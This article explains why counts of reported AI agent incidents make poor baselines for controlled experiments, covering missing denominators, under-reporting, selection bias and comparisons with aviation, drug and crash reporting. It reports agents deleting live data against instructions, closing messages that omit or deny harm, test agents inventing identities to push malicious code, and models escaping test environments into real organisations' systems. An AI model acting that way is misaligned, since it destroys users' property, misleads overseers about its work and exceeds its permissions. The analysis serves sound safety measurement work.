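# Production incidents as baselines for controlled AI experiments

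## The comparison and what it assumes

An incident baseline is a failure rate that developers or researchers derive from reported failures of an AI system and use to judge a new model or safeguard. The rate before the change usually comes from reports of live use, and the rate after it from controlled tests. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from the cases doctors report, and some of the statistical tools for it come from their field.

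An AI agent is software that lets a language model choose and carry out actions, such as running commands or making payments, so its mistakes can delete files or send money. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found 63 publicly reported agent incidents from 2025 that met their study criteria, and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. The totals don't show whether agents failed more often in 2026, more people used them, or more people wrote about their failures.

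Suppose a software team has a coding agent that has deleted live data three times. The team adds a safeguard, gives the agent 20 test tasks, sees no deletions and declares the problem solved. But the team's baseline is only a count of deletions, without the number of runs in which they occurred. Three deletions in 60 runs would be a rate of 5%, while three in 60,000 would be 0.005%. At the lower rate, the team should have expected 20 runs without a deletion even if it had added no safeguard.

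The team is invented, but a similar incident happened in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system (Fortune, 2025). The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, and held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* noted that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases to "prevent this categorically", as quoted by The Stack.

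### Terms

*Production* means use of an AI system by real users or on real systems, rather than in a test. A *run* is one attempt by the system at one task, from the first instruction to the end.

An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside its permission. A deletion that nobody recorded is a failure but not an incident. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, use a similar working definition, "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

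Other catalogues use different criteria for what to include, which affects what their totals measure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that the harm could be brought about. Of its 487 records, 184 involve realized harm, and 280 of the other 303 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation organisation METR, has 44 entries, 18 of them from METR's own capability tests. Using either total as a production baseline for a controlled experiment would therefore partly compare tests with other tests.

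Even the three deletions might not count as three separate incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed the term "variant" for an incident that has the same causes and involves the same system as a known one, with similar harms. Under that scheme, the team has one incident and two variants.

A *baseline* is the failure rate against which someone compares a new model, safeguard or condition. Calculating that rate requires a *denominator*, the number of runs or other opportunities to fail. The team has counted three failures but has not said what the denominator is.

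A *hazard* is the feature of a task or environment that makes a particular failure possible. (Policy documents use the word differently. For the OECD, an AI hazard is roughly a harm that might still happen.) Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit case offline, and in their version the hazard is a test suite connected to the production database. The agent's task is to repair a broken search function. If it runs the tests to check its repair, as a careful programmer would, the tests recreate a table and wipe 1,206 live records.

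In a *controlled experiment*, the researcher sets the condition under study and holds the rest constant. The team's 20 runs only partly fit this description. The team chose the tasks and installed the safeguard, but it did no runs without the safeguard. It can therefore compare the 20 runs only with the production record, which arose under conditions that nobody controlled.

### Three questions in one number

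The *deployment rate* is the share of all production runs, including those that never meet the hazard, in which the agent deletes live data. A company needs this figure to estimate how many customers will lose data next month.

The *conditional failure rate* is the share of runs that fail among those where the hazard is present. Here, it is how often the agent deletes live data when it can reach a live database. This rate can be high even when the deployment rate is tiny, if few users connect the agent to anything valuable.

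Telling whether the safeguard changes either rate requires measuring that rate with and without the safeguard, in runs that are otherwise alike.

Replit's remedies after the deletion, as Fortune listed them, show how different the answers to these questions can be. Separate databases remove the hazard from a run without making the agent more careful. A planning-only mode, in which the agent discusses changes with the user but makes none, also keeps the agent away from the data. Better rollback leaves both rates unchanged but reduces the harm from each deletion.

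Suppose that separating the databases removed the hazard from nine in ten of the runs that would otherwise have met it. The deployment rate would fall by 90%, but a tester who placed a live database within reach in every run would find no improvement, because the conditional failure rate would not have changed. A tester could more easily make the opposite mistake by giving the agent a throwaway database in every run, in which case no agent, however reckless, would lose live data. The imaginary team has not said which kind of database its 20 test tasks used.

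Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that their registry cannot settle any of this. It is a selection of public disclosures with no deployment denominators, so neither a deployment rate nor a conditional failure rate can be calculated from it. It also has no comparison systems, which would be needed to estimate a safeguard's effect.

### From runs to reports

A simple model connects these rates to the number of reports that the public eventually sees:

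expected reports = N × h × p × d × s

N is the number of production runs in some period, h is the share of those runs that meet the hazard, and p is the conditional failure rate. d is the chance that someone notices a failure, and s is the chance that a noticed failure is published. METR acknowledges both of these last two factors when it says that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

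The product N × h × p is the expected number of failures, and h × p is the deployment rate. Treating h × p as the deployment rate assumes that the failure occurs only when the hazard is present. This holds almost by definition for the deletion of live data through a shared database, since an agent with no path to the data cannot delete it. For other failures it is only approximate. Wang and colleagues found that five current models caused harm in up to 1% of test sessions that lacked the suspected cause. Even a rate this low can matter, because most production runs may lack the hazard. If 1% of runs meet the hazard and 2% of those fail, the hazard contributes 0.02% to the deployment rate, while a failure rate of 0.1% in the remaining runs would contribute almost 0.1%, about five times as much.

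Two invented deployments show what the formula does to a count of reports. Each expects exactly six.

| | Widely used agent | Small deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Production runs (N) | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Runs that meet the hazard (h) | 10,000 (1%) | 300 (10%) |
| Failures (p) | 200 (2%) | 30 (10%) |
| Noticed failures (d) | 60 (30%) | 15 (50%) |
| Published reports (s) | 6 (10%) | 6 (40%) |
| Deployment rate (h × p) | 0.02% | 1% |

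The small deployment has a deployment rate fifty times that of the widely used agent. Its conditional failure rate is only five times as high, but its users encounter the hazard ten times as often. The widely used agent still causes more deletions in total, 200 against 30. Paeth and colleagues make a related point about language-model applications with millions of monthly users, where even a fairly small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people.

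Knowing N, the number of runs, would not be enough to compare failure rates. Six reports in a million runs give a rate of 0.0006%, which is 1/33 of the true rate, while six in 3,000 give 0.2%, which is a fifth of the true rate. Dividing reports by runs would therefore suggest that the small deployment fails 333 times as often as the large one, when it actually fails 50 times as often.

The number of reports also varies by chance. If failures and reports arise independently of one another, a process that averages six reports per period will produce between two and eleven in about 96% of periods, so the count can drop from six to three even when the process hasn't changed.

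Statisticians call this the problem of under-reported counts. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) analyses the standard model, in which events occur at some true rate and each has some probability of being recorded, so the counts reflect only the product of the two. Here the true number is N × h × p and the reporting probability is d × s. The large deployment has 200 failures reported at 3% and the small one has 30 reported at 20%, so both products are 6. More data of the same kind does not separate the two factors. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) shows that every pair of values with the same product has the same likelihood, meaning that it fits the counts equally well. Brennan and colleagues point out that one such pair always has a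 reporting probability of 1, meaning that every event is recorded. A developer who treats incident reports as a complete count of failures is assuming that pair, usually without noticing.

Choosing on better grounds requires information from outside the counts. Stoner and colleagues studied tuberculosis in Brazil, where separate inventory studies had estimated that the authorities detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Dividing the reported count by such a rate gives an estimate of the true count. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) works through an example that starts from 1,000 reported cases. If 55% of the patients who see a doctor enter the statistics, about 1,800 saw one; if 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, about 3,000 had symptoms; and if 90% of infections cause symptoms,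 there were about 3,300 infections.

The same division would turn six published deletions into an estimate of all deletions if d and s were known, but the incident reports alone are not enough to determine them. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates, and they note that this overlap between sources cannot show how many events were never disclosed.

### What one verified incident proves

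Masad wrote that the Replit deletion "should never be possible". A single case is enough to show that this standard was not met. If an agent has deleted live data once, h and p were both above zero for that agent in that setting, whatever the values of N, d and s.

A verified count gives a lower bound on the number of failures, but no upper bound. If six deletions in a million runs are genuine and distinct, at least 0.0006% of those runs failed. Stoner and colleagues likewise treat recorded counts as lower bounds on the true ones.

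Doctors have long valued single cases for this reason. Nayak (2010) observes in *The significance of case reports in biomedical publication* that case reports are at times the only way to identify a rare side effect, because detecting one that affects fewer than one patient in 1,000 would require a study of more than 3,000 subjects. The widely used agent in the table deletes data in one run out of 5,000. A trial of 3,000 ordinary runs would have a 45% chance of including at least one deletion, so a developer who relied on the trial alone would more likely than not miss a failure that had already happened 200 times in production.

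*The clinical case report*, a review of the genre, adds that case reports cannot give rates or incidences, because they have no denominator, and that an uncontrolled observation cannot establish a cause. On this view, birth defects in babies, some of whose mothers had taken the drug thalidomide while pregnant, were only grounds for a hypothesis until further studies tested it. Likewise, the deletion at Replit proves that its agent could destroy live data, but not that the shared database was the reason, though that is plausible.

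Wang and colleagues verified the incidents by checking 253 records against the most detailed source they could find for each. They confirmed 168 as written and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Another 7 remained unconfirmed, and 2 conflicted with their sources. One of those 2 was a widely read story about an AI agent that had supposedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so the case isn't evidence of what agents can do.

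An incident proves something only about the system that failed, and systems change. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as tests, 23 of the tests produced no harm with any of five current models, but the same tests did produce harm with older or weaker models. One test recreated an incident in which an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated the mistake.

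## How a failure becomes a reported incident

Before a failure enters an incident baseline, someone usually has to notice it, attribute it to the AI system and disclose it, and then the editors of a catalogue have to accept it. In the formula for expected reports, d represents noticing, and s represents attribution and disclosure together. A formula for expected catalogue entries would need another factor for acceptance.

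The widely used agent in the earlier example deleted data 200 times, and people noticed 60 of the deletions. Suppose they blamed the agent for 24 of those 60 and made 6 of the 24 public, and a catalogue's editors accepted 3 of the 6. The catalogue would then hold 1.5% of the deletions. Some kinds of failure are far more likely than others to reach the catalogue, so those 3 are not a random sample of the 200, and the catalogue contains a different mix of failures from the one that occurred. *Selection bias* is the error that arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones.

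### Noticing the failure

A deleted customer database is easy to notice, but if an agent copies a password into a log file, people may never look at the evidence.

Users often learn what an agent did from its closing message, which is a poor source. In tests that Wang and colleagues built from incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These proportions may differ in production.

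Near misses are even harder to notice. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of agent incidents, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These included inventing identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to merge malicious code. The attempt caused no harm only because the maintainer refused. The institute was looking for such behaviour, but in production the same attempt might have left only a rejected contribution as evidence.

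Unnoticed failures make the count too low. They also make the average recorded failure more severe than the average actual one, because severe failures are easier to notice. Changes in monitoring can also distort comparisons over time. If a company installs better logging along with a new model, the new model may look worse than the old one even if it fails less often, because the logging catches more of its failures.

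### Attributing it to the AI

Attribution errors can make an estimate of agent failures too low or too high. A fault in code that an agent wrote months ago may look like a programmer's mistake and go uncounted. The story that an agent had deleted a Swedish television show would have added a failure that no agent committed if nobody had checked it.

Sometimes the parties disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that an AI coding tool caused an outage at Amazon's cloud service by deleting and recreating an environment. They also cite Amazon's reply that misconfigured access controls were to blame. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can only delete what its permissions allow. Whether the event counts as an agent failure depends on the catalogue's rules.

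Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 of the 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry because the AI's causal role was debatable. Under their labels, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved realized harm. That share could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

### Disclosing it

Companies that build or run AI systems know the most about their failures, but they have a legal reason not to write them down. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that companies may have to hand over detailed internal accounts of a harm in legal discovery, the process through which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending. He notes that many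 companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

In 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in an effort to obtain companies' own accounts. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that only 5.8% of new incidents had received such a response, so most of the database's information about failures comes from outsiders.

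Security researchers have the opposite incentive, because publishing a flaw is often the purpose of their work. Kumar and colleagues observe that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in the record, while successful safeguards are seldom reported. Ranking companies by their number of incidents could therefore reward the one that published least. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 53 incidents involve Anthropic's products, 50 involve OpenAI's and 22 involve Google's. The counts for Anthropic and OpenAI include incidents in the companies' own evaluations, and Wang and colleagues think the numbers probably depend on the size and openness of each user base.

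Disclosure decisions therefore reduce the number of reported failures that could get a company sued and increase the share that researchers provoked on purpose. They also make safeguards look less effective than they are, because a safeguard is usually reported only when it fails.

### Accepting it into a catalogue

Catalogue editors can only accept incidents they come across. The AI Incident Database draws mainly on news and trade media, and Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people, most of them current or former editors, had each submitted hundreds of reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that databases built from news tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. Harm that builds up slowly or spreads thinly over many people is under-represented.

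Editors also decide what counts as one incident, which can greatly change a total. Mengesha and colleagues set out to count the conversations in which a US user sought help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system encouraged them or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries. It found two for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases, but others covered many people at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. From 2024 to 2025, the number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither increase measures how much more often chatbots responded badly.

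### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source for their registry, among them security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They admitted a record only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage that supported it, and they set aside 52 leads for which they could not. How an event became public turned out to predict almost perfectly whether it had harmed anyone:

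| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in live use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The overall share of records with realized harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations the registry contains. More disclosures and demonstrations from security researchers would lower the share even if agents behaved the same.

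A single source can shift these shares by several percentage points. In 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. The independent research site embracethered.com is the main source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31% (81 of 261), and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

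The same problem can make a false comparison look convincing. Among the 336 records, realized harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants, 8% for systems that ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These shares don't show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous, because the records were disclosed in different ways. Only two of the 25 records about approval-based systems came from live attacks or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted each group in the full registry to the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Some of the subgroups behind these adjusted figures contain only one or two records, so they don't show that autonomy is harmless either.

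Kumar and colleagues say that no count in their paper estimates incidence, prevalence or the risk of a vendor's products, because denominators are missing and the composition of the records shifts over time. Who publishes disclosures, media interest, regulations and the number of users all change. One record may also cover a single victim or a whole malware campaign. They also declare a conflict of interest, as their employer sells agent-security products.

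### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

In Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI project, AI agents did most of the collecting through six rounds of web searches. In the first round, eight agents each searched one area of agent use, following a written brief. The later rounds used fixed queries and logged the web addresses they returned, so other researchers can repeat those searches. After merging duplicates and applying written inclusion rules, Wang and colleagues had 253 incidents.

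Another AI agent checked the records against sources such as a company's own analysis of the failure, a security advisory or the victim's account. Nearly a third of the records, 76 in all, needed correction. A baseline built from uncorrected news stories would contain such errors, and a wrong model name is particularly damaging to a comparison between an old model and a new one.

Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the criteria for rebuilding, one of which was that an action chosen by the agent had caused the harm. Only 29 of the 199 are documented only by news coverage. The 199 consist of 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild, 28 incidents from companies' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

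Attackers were far more common in the demonstrations than in the incidents in the wild. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 used prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 10 involved an attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Treating all 199 as a sample of production failures would suggest that 55% involve an attacker, compared with 14% for the incidents in the wild alone.

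The filters affect even the 14% figure. Data loss is the most common harm in the 72 production incidents, with 32 cases, while disclosure of data accounts for 10. People notice when their files are gone, but they may not notice a data theft that leaves the files in place. It is quite possible that attackers cause a larger share of all production failures than of these reported ones.

The filters also affect how to interpret the rise from 63 incidents in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The monthly average rose from 5.3 to 13.6, a factor of about 2.6. If the number of runs grew more than 2.6-fold, and nothing else affected the count, agents failed less often per run in 2026 than in 2025. Wang and colleagues have no figure for the number of runs. They also date incidents by when someone first reported them, so a failure from late 2025 that was first reported in 2026 counts toward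 2026.

The growth was also uneven. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, and those with one rose from 50 to 59. Most incidents with an attacker are demonstrations, so their number depends on how many researchers look for flaws and what they choose to publish. The number without an attacker depends more on how widely people use agents and whether they talk about what went wrong. If companies became more willing to publish their own test failures, that would also have added to the sixfold increase.

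### A comparison with compulsory crash reports

Researchers can rarely compare an incident catalogue with a more complete record of the same kind of event. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because the state requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles.

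Abraham and colleagues borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology. They assigned each of the two series to one of six phases each month, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of the 85 months compared (15.3%). They would have matched in most months if the database had followed the same pattern as the collisions.

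Some matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of months that would match if each series kept its own mix of phases but the months were paired at random. Here it is 9.7%, or about 8 months, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

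Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common. Wang and colleagues had a second model relabel their 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether there had been an attacker in 66 of the 72 cases (92%), but kappa was only 0.68. Most of these incidents had no attacker, so even careless labelling would have produced many matches.

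Much of the mismatch in the vehicle data comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no autonomous-vehicle incident. According to Abraham and colleagues, the state received at least one collision report in every month. When they compared the monthly counts directly, the correlation was 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The collision reports also changed abruptly in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, with no corresponding changes in the database. Abraham and colleagues link the changes in the collision reports to the pandemic and to the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

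The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database because its vehicle entries include Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising and a few incidents outside California, which the state's reports would mostly leave out. The period is also unclear, because the study dates it from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. The exact value of kappa therefore deserves some caution.

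On average, 170 days passed between an autonomous-vehicle incident and its report. Recent months therefore look safer than they will once all the reports have arrived, so almost any recently introduced safeguard would appear to work.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can still learn a lot by reading the individual entries. Using only the database, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after a crash in October 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the collision reports, but the same study also analysed those reports, so this was not a blind test. They also acknowledge that the exercise identified changes in where and how widely companies used the cars, not in how often the cars crashed per mile.

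### Lessons from aviation and drug safety

Aviation has collected voluntary reports for decades. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff can send confidential accounts of unsafe events to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes identifying details but does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that the reports cover only some of the events that staff could have reported. Some people don't know about the system, some groups are more motivated to use it than others, and a person who thinks an event was minor may not bother. Staff who have broken a rule may also file a report to reduce their blame. According to doc.surf's online encyclopedia article *aviation safety reporting system*, the regulator waives the penalty for such reporters, at most once every five years. Reports of a type of violation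 could therefore increase because pilots fear a penalty more, even if they fly no differently.

The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to determine distributions or trends, but says they may be very effective for identifying hazards. NASA does accept them as lower bounds. The same encyclopedia article quotes NASA's example of 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their altitude between 1988 and 1994, which is enough to conclude that the problem was common, no matter how many pilots did not report it.

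NASA also tried to avoid relying on pilots' decisions to file reports by surveying them, since a survey can reach people who would never file one. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), the survey asked pilots how many safety-related events of various types they had experienced, so that analysts could calculate rates and trends. But Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reported that a review had concluded the data should not be used for either purpose.

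Attribution is harder for drug regulators, because patients who take a drug are often already ill. In the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a database called FAERS. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in training slides that nobody has verified the information in the reports and that they cannot establish how often a reaction occurs. According to a guide to the data files, hosted by NBER, an economics research organisation, a reported reaction may come from the underlying disease, another drug or chance, and the reports cannot be used to estimate a drug's risk or to compare drugs. The same objection applies to comparing two AI models by their incident reports.

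Duplicate reports also inflate the count in the drug data. The FDA notes that a consumer and a manufacturer may both submit the same case. The data can produce false alarms too. IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide to the database, describes a warning about suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. The warning began in July 2023 and was reversed after an analysis of 91 trials with more than 100,000 participants.

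Estimates of how many side effects go unreported are unreliable. IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained* repeats a second-hand estimate that no more than 1–10% of serious cases reach the regulator. If that is roughly right, 100 reports could represent anything from 1,000 cases to 10,000 or more. The tuberculosis inventories in Brazil measured detection directly, at between 84% and 91%. Reporting differs so much between fields that an AI developer cannot simply borrow a correction factor from one of them.

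### What compulsory reporting would change

Compulsory reporting, if well enforced, gives the companies it covers much less choice about which failures to disclose. If a government agency also collects the reports under fixed criteria and publishes them, a catalogue of incidents no longer depends on what journalists find interesting. California's collision reports come close to this.

The problems of noticing and attributing failures would remain. They cause little trouble with collisions, because a company usually knows when one of its cars has hit something. But a software company may not know that an agent has copied a customer's password into a log file, in which case it cannot report the failure.

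Drug safety reporting has a related weakness. According to the FDA, manufacturers must forward the reports they receive, but health professionals don't have to report. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, providers of these models must report serious incidents, but businesses that deploy them don't have to.

Existing duties to report AI incidents are also narrow. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and that no authority has to pool or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires anyone to inform the public. Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific reporting duty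 anywhere else as of May 2026. These rules probably would not cover an ordinary business that lost its database to a coding agent.

A duty to report only some incidents can add its own bias. Kumar and colleagues mention a warning from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches, that legal requirements skew which breaches it contains. McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because institutions for reporting them already exist and the politics are easier. That may be the most practical course, but it would increase the share of attacks in the record, even though most known real-world harm involved no attacker.

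Finally, a new reporting duty would distort comparisons over time. Suppose a new law led to the publication of every deletion by the widely used agent that people noticed. Reports would rise from 6 to 60, and the other 140 deletions would stay hidden. A developer who compared the years before and after the law would see ten times as many reported deletions, even though the agent had not changed.

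## Choosing the denominator

Even if all 200 deletions by the widely used agent became public, its developer would need a denominator to calculate a rate. The choice of unit can change that rate by several orders of magnitude and can reverse a comparison between two versions of the same agent.

### The same failures in different units

Suppose 50,000 people used the agent during its million runs, and an average run took 40 actions and 15 minutes. The developer then releases a new version that can handle longer tasks, so one run does the work of four old ones. Users get the same amount of work done, and the agent deletes data 150 times instead of 200.

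| Unit | Old version: total | Old version: rate | New version: total | New version: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 0.4% | 50,000 | 0.3% |
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 250,000 | 0.06% |
| Actions | 40 million | 5 per million | 40 million | 3.75 per million |
| Hours | 250,000 | 0.8 per 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.6 per 1,000 |
| Runs that meet the hazard | 10,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 1.5% |

Measured per run, the new version fails three times as often as the old one. Every other unit in the table shows a 25% improvement. The rate per run is correct, but it misleads here because a run of the new version contains four times as many actions. If every action has the same small chance q of causing a failure, independently of the others, then a run of n actions fails with probability

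1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 5 in a million, this comes to 0.02% for 40 actions and 0.08% for 160. The new version's 0.06% is therefore better than the old version's figure would have been in runs of the same length.

The other units also have faults. A rate per user needs a time period, and it mixes people who start one run a month with people who start fifty a day. A rate per action accounts for run length, but most actions, such as reading a file, cannot delete anything, so an agent can lower its rate by taking more harmless steps. A rate per hour depends on speed, so if faster hardware halves the time each run takes, the rate doubles even though the agent makes the same mistakes.

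The number of runs in which the hazard was present is the most informative denominator for studying the failure itself, but it is the hardest to obtain. A developer can get the total number of runs from a server log, but someone has to search the runs without incidents to find out which had access to a live database.

Choosing a denominator is also difficult in medicine. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three possible denominators for harm from AI in hospitals: every model output, every decision a clinician makes in response to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no clinician sees. If ten patients came to harm in 1,000 encounters with 200 outputs each, the rate would be 1% per encounter and 0.005% per output. Santoro adds that each choice implies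 a different view of who is responsible.

### Why reports seldom include a total

People report failures one at a time, and they don't report runs in which nothing went wrong. A customer who lost a database knows about the run that caused the loss and perhaps a few others. An editor who compiles these reports into a catalogue cannot count the runs that nobody reported.

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI where missing totals are largely not a problem, because regulators can obtain the miles driven as well as the crashes. Elsewhere, the totals are usually missing because nobody has to publish them. There is no register of generative AI use. Employers don't have to disclose when they use AI to help screen job applicants, and the vendors of hiring software don't report how many decisions it influences. Most electronic health records don't mark which decisions involved AI.

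Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026. Turning this count into a rate would require knowing how often people used all the systems the database covers, in a unit that makes sense for both a chatbot and a car.

A count of zero also needs a denominator. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That result is more reassuring if many of the runs gave agents a way to reach third parties than if few did.

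### Two disclosures with known totals

Evaluators start every run themselves, so they can count the ones without incidents. In the summer of 2026, two organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability, and both said how many runs they had examined. The incidents were unplanned but happened in tests, so neither incident rate describes production. They still show how much the denominator can matter, even when evaluators have counted it.

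On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start searching the records of its own cyber evaluations two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. They involved six of the 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access", or 4.3 runs per 100,000.

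Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. An incident baseline built from victims' reports would therefore have missed both cases.

The other disclosure, from August 2026, concerned the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff then reviewed every run. Those 10 runs are 8.2% of the total, about 1,900 times Anthropic's figure.

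Anthropic's Mythos 5 took part in one of the six runs that Anthropic found, and it was also responsible for 17 of AISI's 19 actions. The gap between Anthropic's and AISI's results therefore doesn't show that AISI tested far more dangerous models.

### Where the gap comes from

The two evaluations differed in almost everything that could affect the rate:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | AISI, August 2026 |
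|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 from many cyber evaluations | 122 on two simulated networks |
| Failure counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet |
| Models | Claude models; no run totals by model | Seven models, including Claude and GPT |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs that failed | Open on purpose |
| What the agents were told | In the runs that failed, that they had no internet access | No specific instruction to limit their use of it |
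| Cyber safeguards | Off in the runs that failed | Off |
| Search for failures | Automated search of a very large set | Automated and expert manual review of every run |

Anthropic counted only successful break-ins to real systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's most serious attempts failed, so many of its 19 actions might not have met Anthropic's criterion.

The tasks also differed in how strongly they pushed an agent towards the internet. Both organisations gave agents a piece of data to find on a simulated network. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably encourage such behaviour, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Several of Anthropic's failing runs also involved a target that the model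 could not reach, but the company did not say how many of the other 141,000 runs did too.

AISI's 8.2% also depends on which models it chose to run. AISI reports 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 44 for the other five models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine failing runs must have been Mythos 5's. The rates are 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43), 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35) and zero for the rest (0 of 44). If AISI had left Mythos 5 out, its headline figure would have been 1.3%.

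Safeguards explain little of the gap, because both organisations had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The missing classifiers are, however, a good reason not to apply either rate to production. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives another reason: cyber evaluations reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, so they are unusually likely to produce this behaviour.

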